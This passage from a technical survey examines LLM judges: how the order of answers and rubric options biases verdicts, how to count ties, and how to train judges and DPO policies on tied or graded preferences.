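In this model, consistency also depends on the quality gap, which explains why consistency scores vary so much between datasets. If β stays at 0.6 and the gap rises from 0.4 to 3, A wins 97.3% of the time when first and 91.7% when second, and the same judge's two orders agree on 89% of pairs instead of 48%. Shi and colleagues found this pattern in their data. Consistency was lowest for systems of similar quality and rose as the gap widened, while the length of the answers had very little effect. A judge tested on easy pairs will therefore look more consistent than it will be on close ones, which are common when a policy generates several answers to the same prompt.

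### Current judges differ in direction

Two studies from 2026 fitted this shift to recent judges. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, had 15 judges compare answers to factual questions, which they assembled from true and false statements so that they knew each answer's quality. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, had three judges compare summaries of news articles from SummEval, a dataset with human ratings. *BayesJudge* defines its shift as half of β, so the table doubles its figures:

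| Judge | β on factual answers | β on news summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.42 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +1.36 | |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.95 | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.05 | −4.70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.84 | −1.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | −1.30 | |
| DeepSeek-chat | −2.40 | |

A judge choosing between two equally good answers picks the first 81% of the time if its β is 1.42, and 8% of the time if its β is −2.40. Stronger models are not reliably closer to zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 are farther from zero than some much cheaper judges, although they correctly identified the five best answers in every set of 30. They could do this because the quality gaps were clear and the researchers had collected judgments of every pair in both orders. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 comes from a single set.

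A judge's position bias on one task can be a poor guide to its bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had practically no shift on the factual answers but strongly favored the second position on the summaries. Among the 908 summary pairs where its verdict changed with the order, it picked the second summary both times in 794 cases and the first both times in only one. Most of the other 113 probably involved a tie in one order. The studies used different prompts as well as different texts, and *BayesJudge* allowed ties, so it is unclear which difference matters most. A developer therefore has to measure β with the prompt and the kind of answers that the judge will be used on.

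Position bias can also make a nearly useless judge look competent. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for RRM-7B, a judge trained to reason before its verdict, on PPE-IFEval, a benchmark of instruction-following answers. The judge's accuracy was 75.8% with the answers in one order and 29.6% with every pair reversed. When the order was random for each pair, accuracy was 51.0%, about the same as guessing.

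A swing that large requires most of the correct answers to be in the same position. If all of them were, and every pair had the same quality gap, a gap of 0.14 and a shift of 1.0 would reproduce both fixed-order results. A published accuracy figure from a single fixed order can therefore mostly reflect how the dataset's creators arranged the answers.

### The order of options in a rubric

A judge that scores one answer at a time can still prefer a position, because its prompt often contains a list of options, such as a rubric describing what deserves each score from 1 to 5. The judge chooses among these descriptions much as it would in a multiple-choice test. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight judges the same rubrics with the scores listed in ten different orders, so that each score appeared in each place twice. A judge with no position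 preference would choose each place 20% of the time.

On the SummEval summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the bottom option in the list 31.4% of the time and the top option 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the top option more often, 27.8% of the time compared with 16.8% for the bottom. GPT-OSS-120B chose each close to 20% of the time. For five of the six judges, bias was lowest on scales with three or five options and higher on scales with two or nine.

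These preferences can change which answer wins. When the researchers replaced the scores from the usual order with the average over all ten orders, the top-rated of four answers changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Position bias probably does not explain all of these changes, because GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, still changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts. With a fixed order, a judge tends to return the same whole number every time, so answers often tie. Averaging over orders breaks those ties, which can change the winner even if the judge has no position bias.

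A prompt that asks for several scores, such as coherence, relevance and fluency, also lists the criteria in some order. Changing that order shifted the scores significantly in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. In the worst case, Qwen3.5-9B's average score for a criterion moved by 0.80 points on a five-point scale depending on the criterion's position.

Shuffling the list and averaging the results can remedy position bias with fairly few extra calls. Averaging over ten orders improved correlation with human ratings, and three orders achieved 70% of that improvement, while five achieved 87%. Ten repeats of the same order achieved only 8%, because a judge at temperature zero mostly gives the same output each time. The improvement from shuffling was statistically clear in eight of twelve combinations of judge and dataset, mainly for judges with a strong bias, so it is worth testing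 for bias before adding the extra calls.

### When the data reveal the shift

Judging a pair in only one order doesn't separate the position shift from the quality gap. If A always comes first and its log-odds of being preferred are 1.0, the gap could be 0.4 and the shift 0.6. The gap could also be 1.0 with no shift, or A could be the worse answer, with a gap of −0.5 and a shift of 1.5. More calls in the same order would only measure the sum more precisely.

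The other order supplies the missing equation. Call A's log-odds ℓ₁ when it comes first and ℓ₂ when it comes second. Adapted to the notation used here, the solution in *BayesJudge* is:

Δ = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)/2

β = (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)/2

In the example, ℓ₁ is 1.0 and ℓ₂ is −0.2, which recovers the gap of 0.4 and the shift of 0.6. The solution also works if the judge can declare ties, as long as the developer computes the log-odds from the probabilities of A and B alone.

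A developer who sees only the verdicts can estimate β from the pairs where the two orders give different winners. In the table of swap outcomes above, the judge picked the answer shown first in both orders in 40.2% of cases and the answer shown second in both orders in 12.1%. The ratio of these rates is 3.32, and it equals e^(2β) because the quality gap cancels. So β is half the natural logarithm of the ratio, or 0.6, whatever mixture of easy and close pairs the data contain. About 200 swapped pairs would give an estimate of a β this size to within roughly ±0.23.

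SummEval provides a check on real data. GPT-4o-mini picked the summary shown first both times on 27 pairs and the one shown second both times on 273, so β is ½ ln(27/273), or −1.16. The full statistical model in *BayesJudge* gave −1.14. Both calculations assume independent calls, and they overstate the shift if the judge makes the same error in both orders.

The position shift β can be measured without swapping every pair if the answers share one quality scale. Suppose the judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A. The three quality gaps add up to zero, so the three log-odds add up to 3β. NVIDIA's ring of neighbouring answers has this structure. A benchmark that always shows the baseline first lacks it, so β cannot be distinguished from a better or worse baseline.

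Xu, Zeng and colleagues prove that the same approach fails for length bias. An answer's position changes from one prompt to the next, but its length is the same in every comparison. If a long answer does better than a short one by 0.5 on the log-odds scale, it may be better by 0.5, or it may be equally good and receive a bonus of 0.5 for its length. Both explanations predict the same result for every comparison. The researchers checked this on 48 sets of verdicts, the largest with 6,320 comparisons, and found that changing the assumed length bonus never changed how well the model fitted the data.

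Without evidence such as trusted labels or a short and a long version of the same content, estimating length bias requires assuming that length and quality are unrelated. This was true by design for the constructed factual answers. Correcting for length there raised the share of the five best answers recovered by the rankings from 0.61 to 0.85, while a majority vote over both orders left it at 0.61. On SummEval, where longer summaries tended to be better, a length correction made the ranking worse.

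### What each remedy costs

The remedies for position bias lead to different preference rates. For the pair with a gap of 0.4 and a shift of 0.6, the correct rate for A is 59.9%:

| Remedy | Calls per pair | Rate for A | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, A always first | 1 | 73.1% | Keeps the whole shift |
| Random order | 1 | 59.1% | Each single label is still biased |
| Both orders, a split counts as half a win | 2 | 59.1% | Doubles the cost |
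| Both orders, agreeing verdicts only | 2 | 69.0% | Loses 52.3% of pairs and overstates the gap |
| Both orders, averaged log-odds | 2 | 59.9% | Needs token probabilities |
| One order, subtract an estimated β | 1, plus a test set | 59.9% | Needs token probabilities and a stable β |

Randomizing the order of the two answers is the default because it requires no extra judge calls. It works for averages over many prompts because the position bias helps each side about equally often. It does not help with a single decision, such as which of two answers to show a user, because that verdict still comes from one order. In reinforcement learning, random order turns the bias into extra noise in each reward.

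When a developer runs the judge in both orders, the treatment of split verdicts should depend on how the labels will be used. Xu, Liu and colleagues used two methods with their own judge, Rubric-ARM. For DPO, they kept only pairs on which both orders agreed. For reinforcement learning, they compared each new answer with a reference answer in both orders and gave it a reward of 1 for two wins, 0.5 for one and 0 for none. In the example, this reward averages 0.591, so it avoids the overconfidence of the filtered labels. Filtering is reasonable when training requires only the right winner and the developer has plenty of pairs, but it removes mostly close pairs, which may be the most useful ones for improving a good policy.

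If token probabilities are available, averaging them over the two orders uses more of the judge's information than counting wins. Wang and colleagues got a large gain in accuracy from this with Llama-3.1-8B. For a judge with a strong shift, it is better to average the log-odds. For example, with Claude Haiku 4.5's shift of −4.70 and a quality gap of 0.4 in A's favour, the judge gives A a probability of 0.013 when it comes first and 0.994 when it comes second. The average probability is 0.504, which makes the answers look nearly equal, whereas the average log-odds is 0.4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.599. Both methods pick the same winner when the judge chooses between two options, so the difference matters only if the developer uses the strength of the preference. Log-odds become unreliable when the judge writes an explanation first, because the probabilities after it are nearly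 always close to 0 or 1.

Once β has been estimated, subtracting it takes half as many judge calls as a full swap. This method assumes that the shift is the same for every pair. That is doubtful for judges like GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had almost no overall position preference on MT-Bench but a noticeable one on DevBench. The developer would have to estimate β separately for each type of task and again after any change to the prompt or the model. A full swap doesn't need this assumption because it uses each pair's own shift.

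Telling the judge to ignore the order is the simplest remedy, but it has very little effect. When Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues added this instruction to their rubric prompts, the bias was 0.99 times as strong as before. Asking for a step-by-step check reduced it to 0.92 times its original strength, and giving two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it to 0.66 times. These results concern the order of score options, but there is similar evidence for pairs of answers. Shi and colleagues used MT-Bench's own templates, and the standard one already tells the judge to avoid position biases, so the disagreement in their results persisted despite the instruction.

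### Training judges to be consistent

A developer who trains a judge can try to remove the bias during training instead of calling the judge twice on every pair. The simplest method is to shuffle the order of the answers, so that position never predicts the correct label. Xu, Liu and colleagues did this with Rubric-ARM, which writes a list of criteria for the prompt and then compares the answers against it. Across six benchmarks, flipping the order changed its accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on average, compared with 22.1 for RRM-7B.

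Shuffling may explain only part of the stability. Rubric-RM, an earlier judge that also writes criteria first but learned by imitating examples, changed by just 2.5 points, so much of the stability could come from having explicit criteria to check.

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge without human labels. The judge compares each pair of answers eight times, and the training target combines the majority verdict with the targets from earlier rounds. Each verdict earns a reward for matching the target, plus a small bonus if its explanation is close in meaning to the others. In testing, the researchers counted a pair as correct only if the judge was right with the answers in both orders. Qwen3-4B's average score on RewardBench and JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, was 59.9% before training, 61.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning on human labels, and 65.2%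 after training with ConsistRM.

A judge can improve on this measure just by becoming more accurate, so it helps to compare the result with ordinary accuracy. On RewardBench, the untrained model's accuracy fell by 8.9 points, from 78.6% to 69.7%, when it had to be right in both orders. The drop was still 8.6 points after ordinary reinforcement learning, but 6.1 points with ConsistRM. ConsistRM rewards agreement between repeated verdicts, not between orders, but it still reduced the dependence on order, leaving about two thirds of the original loss.

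A more direct approach is to reward agreement between orders. Standard GRPO can fail to correct even a judge that always picks the first answer. Suppose A is the correct answer in a training pair. Every sampled verdict is right when A comes first, for a reward of +1, and wrong when B comes first, for a reward of −1. GRPO treats the two orders as separate prompts and subtracts each prompt's mean reward, so every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

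Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) introduce PA-GRPO in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*. It puts both orders into one group with a shared mean. In the example, the correct verdicts now get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, so training pushes the judge away from picking the first answer when that answer is B. PA-GRPO also matches each verdict in one order with a verdict in the other. Both get a bonus of λ if they choose the same answer and a penalty of λ if they do not. They trained three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, using human votes from Chatbot Arena for the pairwise task. On seven benchmarks of judging and multiple-choice questions, PA-GRPO reduced the bias substantially while overall performance stayed high.

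The size of the bonus needs care because a judge can be consistently wrong. Ignoring the small rewards for length and format, a judge earns −1 + λ per verdict if it is wrong in both orders, and −λ on average if it is right in only one. If λ is above 0.5, a judge that is always wrong therefore earns more than one that is right half the time. Tracking accuracy in both orders alongside consistency would expose this failure, which would look like an improvement if only consistency were measured.

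## Deciding what a tie means and how to count it

Many developers record a tie when the judge picks a different winner depending on which response comes first. Ties also occur when the judge declares one or when two scores happen to match, and all of these get the same label. The cause of a tie matters because a counting rule that recovers the true quality gap from one kind of tie can distort it with another.

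### Where ties come from

Some ties are correct, as when a user asks two models for the capital of Australia and both reply "Canberra". Other ties reflect the judge's limits. A judge that lacks the relevant knowledge may give equal ratings to two explanations, written for a child, of why the sky is blue, even though one contains a false claim. A better judge would prefer one of the explanations but still call the "Canberra" answers a tie.

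Pointwise scores also produce ties through rounding. If a judge's underlying ratings of two answers are 7.6 and 8.4, both round to 8 and the answers tie, while the smaller difference between 7.4 and 7.6 becomes a win, 8 to 7. Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) faced similarly coarse scores in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*. They had GPT-4.1 list the facts that a good answer should contain, about 12.5 per question, and scored each answer by how many it covered. They treated score differences of up to 0.07 as ties. When they drew the facts from the two answers alone, the lists were shorter and the scores coarser, so they widened the margin to 0.1.

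The same researchers also had GPT-4.1 compare the answers directly, with a tie option. The 5,103 questions came from Search Arena, a site where people vote on answers from models with web search. The human voters called 20.5% of these comparisons ties and another 11.4% "both bad", while GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% ties. The prompt reserved ties for answers that cite the same sources and give nearly identical information, which probably explains part of the difference. Where people had picked a winner, GPT-4.1 agreed with them more often than the fact-based score did (2,298 cases against 1,862). But it also picked the opposite winner more often (1,102 against 817), because it so rarely called a tie.

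Disagreement between orders can produce far more ties. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters compare search passages that human assessors had already graded for relevance. The judges had to pick a winner, and the researchers recorded a tie whenever a judge picked different winners in the two orders. Depending on the judge and dataset, 24% to 45% of pairs became ties. Even when one passage was among the best for the query and the other was irrelevant, nearly a third of pairs were recorded as ties.

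Those judges had no tie option to overuse, so the figures measure how much their choices depended on order. The judges also seemed confident. On about three quarters of the tied pairs, they gave their choice a probability above 95% in both orders, even though the two choices contradicted each other.

With so many ties, the rule for counting them can decide whether a judge looks good. On the 2019 data, Qwen-3-8B chose the better passage in both orders on 50.6% of pairs, chose the worse one in both on 4.0%, and gave conflicting verdicts on 45.4%. Its accuracy is 50.6% if these ties count as errors, 73.3% if each counts as half a success, and 92.7% if they are left out.

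### How stricter instructions turn real differences into ties

Judges with a tie option can overuse it too, especially when the prompt tells them what to disregard. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) studies this with TraceJudgeBench, a benchmark about citations. Many systems now show sources beside their answers, and judges reward the display itself. Given two answers with the same content, GPT-5.5 preferred the one with added source labels 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. The benchmark tests whether telling judges to ignore citations, the obvious remedy, also makes them miss differences that matter.

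Its pairs fall into three main tiers. In each pair, one answer is plain and the other displays citations:

| Tier | Pairs | Difference apart from the display | Desired verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 400 | None | Tie |
| Soft | 100 | The plain answer is slightly more specific | Tie is acceptable |
| Moderate | 100 | The cited answer omits or weakens a step in its support | Plain answer |

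In one moderate pair, the question is where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled. Both answers correctly give Coahuila, Mexico, and both describe the Mascogos, the people who live there. Only the plain answer includes the evidence that connects the Mascogos to the Black Seminoles.

Two annotators, who did not know which verdict the researchers expected, checked the soft and moderate pairs. They agreed on every moderate pair, preferring the plain answer in 91 and calling the other nine ties. Both preferred the plain answer on only one soft pair, and at least one annotator chose a tie on 96% of the soft pairs. The equivalent pairs needed less checking because the researchers had made them by adding a display to an existing answer.

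Zhao and colleagues then gave the judges five increasingly strict prompts. The table shows how often each judge called a moderate pair a tie, over both orders. The last row is a two-step alternative:

| Instruction | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0: choose the better answer | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| L1: don't prefer an answer merely for looking cited | 0% | 2.5% | 3% | 2% | 0.5% |
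| L2: ignore citations, length and polish by themselves | 1% | 9% | 17% | 10% | 3% |
| L3: correctness first, then support and reasoning | 1% | 28.5% | 21% | 8% | 57% |
| L4: tie if the final answers are equally correct | 98% | 89% | 85% | 74.5% | 48% |
| Two-step protocol | 1% | 0% | 3% | 1.5% | 3.5% |

The cited answer won at most 2% of these comparisons, so almost every verdict that wasn't a tie was right. The jump at L4 is unsurprising, because that prompt includes an explicit instruction to disregard missing support when the final answers match. The L3 result is more worrying, because that prompt makes completeness of support the tiebreaker, yet Claude, DeepSeek and Gemma often called a tie.

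The judges mostly called ties on pairs where people had a preference. At L3, Claude called a tie in at least one order on 42 of the 100 moderate pairs, but the annotators had called ties on only five of those 42. For DeepSeek, it was five of 33. The annotators called ties on nine of the 100 pairs, so picking 42 and 33 pairs at random would have included about four and three of their ties. A tie from either judge was therefore very weak evidence that a person would see a tie.

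The mild warning at L1 looks like the best single prompt in these results. At L0, the three commercial judges preferred the cited answer in 10% to 50.5% of soft comparisons. L1 reduced this to zero and added at most three percentage points of ties on the moderate pairs. However, under L1, GPT-5.5 and Claude picked the plain answer in about a fifth of soft comparisons, where people mostly saw a tie.

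A developer who tested only equivalent pairs would miss the damage, because L4 correctly produced ties on essentially all of them. Pairs with one right and one wrong answer would not reveal it either, because accuracy on them stayed at 93% or higher in the reported settings. The test set also needs pairs with a real but moderate difference.

The result partly held on a second set of 50 pairs about financial calculations, where the cited answer skipped an arithmetic step. DeepSeek's share of correct verdicts fell to 46% at L3, but Claude's was still 94%. Rewording the L2 and L3 prompts changed Claude's results little, as long as the judge could still use the quality of the reasoning to break a tie. A version that required a tie whenever the final answers matched produced 100% ties.

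The two-step protocol removes the display before judging. In the first call, the model converts both answers into records with fixed fields, including the final answer, supporting facts, links in the reasoning, missing support and unsupported claims, and leaves out source titles and citation marks. The second call compares the two records without access to the original answers. On the moderate pairs, this raised the share of correct verdicts to between 96.5% and 100%. The three commercial judges still called every comparison of equivalent HotpotQA answers a tie.

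The protocol uses about four times as many tokens as a single call and costs 5.3 to 5.9 times as much. With GPT-5.5, it cost $18.60 to $21.60 per 1,000 comparisons, against perhaps $3 to $4 for single calls. Its success is also hard to interpret because the record has a field for missing support, so the first call may already do most of the judging, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Under the protocol, Claude also went further than the annotators, choosing the plain answer in all 200 comparisons, including those for the nine pairs that both annotators had called ties.

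The two-step protocol also changed a ranking of whole systems. GPT-5.5 compared four systems on 200 questions, with a tie counting as half a win. Two of the systems gave the same full answers, but only one included citations. Under the L0 prompt, the system with citations scored 98% and the one without scored 67%, but under the two-step protocol both scored 83%.

### What a draw says about two systems

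A tie between two answers can be correct even when one of the systems behind them is better. Arena sites, where people vote on pairs of answers, often use rating rules borrowed from chess. Under the Elo rule, each vote changes a system's rating by K × (result − expected result), where a win is 1, a draw is 0.5 and K sets the step size. A system rated 200 points above its opponent has an expected result of 0.76. If both systems are asked for the capital of Australia, which is unlikely to show which one is better, they may both reply "Canberra". If the voter then calls a draw, the stronger system loses 8.3 points at K = 32 and the weaker one gains them.

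Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested whether updating ratings after draws helps. They used about 160,000 human votes on text, search and image models, of which 30% to 40% were draws. They went through the votes in order, predicting each outcome from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. Skipping the update after every draw improved the predictions, even though they still had to cover draws. The average relative improvement ranged from 0.5% for TrueSkill, a rating system made for video games, to 3.0% for Elo. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen votes made practically no difference, so the improvement came from ignoring draws in particular.

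The absolute gain was small. On the search data, for instance, Elo's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. But if draws carried useful evidence that two systems were equal, ignoring them should have made the predictions worse.

Draws were more closely related to the question than to the gap between the two systems' ratings. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 queries for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest queries and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the systems' ratings made almost no difference, except that draws were slightly rarer among the tenth of votes with the largest gaps (relative risk 0.89 to 0.96).

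A tie can therefore describe two answers accurately but still be poor evidence about the systems that wrote them. These ties came from human votes, and an LLM judge's ties may follow another pattern, especially if it calls ties as rarely as GPT-4.1 did on Search Arena. But easy questions will produce equal answers whoever the judge is, so a developer who wants to separate two strong systems needs questions hard enough for one of them to fail.

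### Two formulas for ties

Two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model allow for ties, and they rest on different ideas about why a judge calls one. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, set out both. Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, adds a threshold, log θ:

P(A wins) = σ(Δ − log θ)

P(B wins) = σ(−Δ − log θ)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

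The judge estimates the quality gap with some random error and calls a tie if the estimated gap is smaller than the threshold. If θ is 1, the threshold is zero and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Davidson's model, from 1970, instead adds a weight for ties, ν:

P(A wins) = e^(Δ/2) / (e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2) + ν)

P(B wins) = e^(−Δ/2) / (e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2) + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2) + ν)

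Here the odds of A winning rather than B are e^Δ, however common ties are. The probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, so it is highest when the answers are equally good. Some papers write 2ν where this formula has ν, so their values must be doubled before being used here.

Suppose the gap is 0.4 and ν is 1. Then e^0.2 is 1.221, e^(−0.2) is 0.819, and the denominator is 3.040. A wins 40.2% of the time, B wins 26.9%, and 32.9% are ties. If the developer drops the ties, A wins 0.402/0.671 = 59.9% of the remaining comparisons, which recovers the gap of 0.4. If each tie counts as half a win, A's rate is 0.402 + 0.164 = 56.6%, and the estimated gap shrinks to 0.27.

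With Rao and Kupper's model and a log θ of 0.7, ties are about as common but the estimates change. The third row of the table adds the judge from the order-swap example, with a position shift of 0.6 and independent calls. The true gap is 0.4 in every row:

| How the ties arise | A wins | Tie | B wins | Gap if ties are dropped | Gap if ties are half-wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 40.2% | 32.9% | 26.9% | 0.40 | 0.27 |
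| Rao–Kupper, log θ = 0.7 | 42.6% | 32.5% | 25.0% | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| The two orders disagree | 32.9% | 52.3% | 14.8% | 0.80 | 0.37 |

Under Rao and Kupper's model, dropping ties exaggerates the gap between two answers because the threshold turns a larger share of the weaker answer's wins into ties. Without a tie option, A would win 59.9% of comparisons and B 40.1%. The threshold turns 29% of A's wins and 38% of B's into ties. Under Davidson's model, both answers lose the same share of their wins to ties, so dropping ties doesn't exaggerate the gap.

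### Choosing between dropping ties and counting them as half

A developer can't tell from one pair's results which model is right. Davidson's model, with a gap of 0.53 and a ν of 1, fits the Rao–Kupper rates in the table almost perfectly. Testing many pairs on a common quality scale can help, because the two models predict different tie rates as the gap changes. Repeated calls on pairs with trusted labels also help by showing whether the judge's ties are concentrated on the close pairs.

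Both models may fit poorly. When Ameli and colleagues applied them to human votes from Chatbot Arena with a single tie parameter, the errors on ties exceeded 10%. Letting the parameter vary with the two systems reduced the error by two orders of magnitude. So the quality gap doesn't fully explain why some pairings produce more ties than others. This agrees with the weak link that Tang and colleagues found between ratings and draws, although a weak link alone isn't evidence against the formulas, since they can predict one too. With ν at 1, Davidson's model predicts 33.3% ties between equal systems and 30.7% between systems that differ by 1 on the log-odds scale, or about 174 Elo points.

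Counting ties as half-wins is safer when they come from a judge's verdicts disagreeing between the two answer orders, because dropping those ties doubles the gap. It is also more accurate for a judge with a threshold like the one in the table, though fitting the threshold is better. Dropping ties is right when their cause removes the same share of each side's wins, such as when a judge sometimes fails to return a usable verdict regardless of the answers.

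If the answers really are equal, how to count a tie depends on what the developer wants to know. Suppose two systems give equivalent answers to 60% of questions, and system A wins 70% of the rest. Dropping the ties gives A a win rate of 70%, which describes the questions where the choice of system matters. Counting them as half-wins gives 58%, which describes the full mix of questions.

For a single pair, the answer with more wins is the winner under both rules. But the choice of rule can reverse a ranking of systems with different tie rates. Suppose system X has 50 wins, 40 ties and 10 losses against a baseline, and system Y has 62 wins, 18 ties and 20 losses. Y leads 71% to 70% if ties count as half-wins, but X leads 83% to 76% if ties are dropped. A published win rate should therefore come with the rule used and the number of ties. The number of ties also affects how many prompts a comparison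 needs.

A fitted model can use ties as evidence without giving them a fixed value in advance. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) does this for features such as work experience in job applications. An LLM judge describes how two items differ, and if it omits a feature, the model treats the omission as evidence that the items are similar in that respect. The model also estimates how readily the judge mentions each feature and the judge's position shift, so that neither distorts the scores. On 200 artificial cover letters, the method recovered every feature the researchers had planted. Its equations closely resemble Davidson's, and the same approach would suit ordinary verdicts from a judge with a tie option and a position bias.

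### Training on tied pairs

Because DPO needs a winner for each pair, developers often throw away the close pairs. The Llama 3 team, for example, kept only pairs whose chosen answer was rated "better" or "significantly better". In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) considered this wasteful and tested two variants of DPO that can learn from ties. DPO-RK uses Rao and Kupper's formula in place of Bradley–Terry, and DPO-D uses Davidson's.

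A pair with a winner still pushes the two implicit scores apart, while a tied pair pulls them together. The pull is zero when the scores are equal and grows with the gap between them. Chen and colleagues set the parameters so that equal answers tie half the time. At those settings, a tied pair whose scores differ by 2 pulls them together with weight 0.67 in DPO-RK and 0.23 in DPO-D.

The experiments covered translation and summarization. For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 versions of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them against a reference. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two different versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries, the researchers used an earlier DPO model to find the closest pair for each prompt. They labelled one answer in each tied pair as the winner so that ordinary DPO could also train on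 these pairs.

Adding the tied pairs made ordinary DPO worse at both tasks. It also kept the policy closer to its starting copy, which makes sense because a pair with no real winner gives no reason to change the policy's preference. DPO-RK and DPO-D, trained on the same data, performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs, and their policies stayed closer to the starting copy.

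The variants also learned to recognize ties. With Rao and Kupper's formula as the classifier, ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs correctly identified 87.1% of new clear pairs but only 33.1% of new ties. DPO-RK identified 74.5% of the clear pairs and 71.7% of the ties. The standard deviation of the implicit score gap on tied pairs fell from 13.2 to 1.3, so ordinary DPO had been giving very different scores to translations of nearly equal quality.

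*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) examines what happens when labelers cannot record a tie. It assumes that people follow Rao and Kupper's model and pick at random when they see no difference. On average, this is the same as counting ties as half-wins, so a Bradley–Terry reward model learns a gap that is too small. In the example above, it would learn 0.36 instead of 0.4. With a θ of 5, which makes ties much more common, it would learn only 0.22.

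θ and the true gap determine the size of this error, so Liu and colleagues could correct for it during training. They tested the correction with DPO on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences collected by Anthropic. For a model with 160 million parameters, accuracy on new pairs rose from 53.3% to 60.4% at the best of three θ values. A model with 2.8 billion parameters trained with the correction beat one trained with ordinary DPO in 55.8% of decided comparisons according to one LLM judge and 53.7% according to another. The correction requires guessing θ, because data without ties can't show how often people would have chosen one.

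The researchers also had Llama3-70B and Qwen2-72B mark ties in HH-RLHF, because few human datasets included them. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama marked 847 (about 0.5%) and Qwen marked 3,553 (about 2.2%). The researchers had to increase the proportion of tied pairs in the training data to see any effect. DPO trained with these pairs as ties then beat DPO trained on the original winners, and its advantage grew as the proportion increased. The advantage was smaller with Qwen's labels, possibly because many of the pairs it marked as ties had a real preference.

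Both papers support modelling ties explicitly rather than forcing a winner, but the evidence is limited. The tied pairs came from an automatic metric, a DPO model or an LLM, and the largest policy had 7 billion parameters. The results on stricter prompts also raise the concern that a judge may call ties on pairs that differ in quality, and training on those ties would teach the policy that the difference doesn't matter. A developer should compare a sample of the judge's ties with reference labels before training on them.

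### When equal answers should get equal rewards

Ties matter for reward models too, even though the scores they give two answers are almost never exactly equal. For "Name a color of the rainbow", a good reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally and both well above "brown". *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 102 such prompts in a subset called Ties. A model's score on this subset depends partly on whether it ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one, and partly on whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

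Suppose a reward model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.8, "blue" 2.5 and "brown" 1.2. The correct answers differ by at most 0.5, and the lowest of them is 1.3 above "brown", so the model meets both conditions. If "red" instead got 6.0, the ranking would still be correct, but the spread among the correct answers would be 3.5. A policy trained with those rewards would gain more by switching from "blue" to "red" than from "brown" to "blue", and would learn to answer "red" every time. Exact ties among correct answers would remove that pressure, since GRPO's advantages are zero when all the rewards in a group are equal.

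Among the leading models of 2025, scores on the Ties subset ranged from 67.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 90.6 for LMUnit-Llama3.1-70B, a model trained for evaluation. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall average but scored 81.2 on Ties, so high accuracy at picking the right answer did not guarantee sensible distances between answers. Ties scores were also less closely related to best-of-n performance than scores on most other subsets. Malik and colleagues attribute this to their selection tasks, which did not test how a model handles several correct answers.

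## Turning graded verdicts into calibrated training labels

A reward model can rank answers correctly and still get the distances between their scores wrong. Graded verdicts carry information about those distances, but someone has to decide how much more "much better" should count than "slightly better". Arena-Hard weights them three to one when it counts wins. In training, the weighting affects how far apart the model puts two rewards, and developers often choose the numbers by intuition.

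### Three rules with hand-picked numbers

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, compare three common ways to build grades into the loss. In the table, g is the labelled winner's score minus the loser's, and the settings run from the strongest grade to the weakest:

| Rule | Loss for one pair | Published setting | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −log σ(g − m) | m = 3, 2, 1, 0 | Llama 2 |
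| Weight | −w × log σ(g) | w = 3, 2, 1 | HelpSteer2 |
| Soft label | −p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log σ(−g) | for example p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 | Gunter and colleagues |

The four grades are "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better". HelpSteer2, a dataset of graded human preferences, has only the first three.

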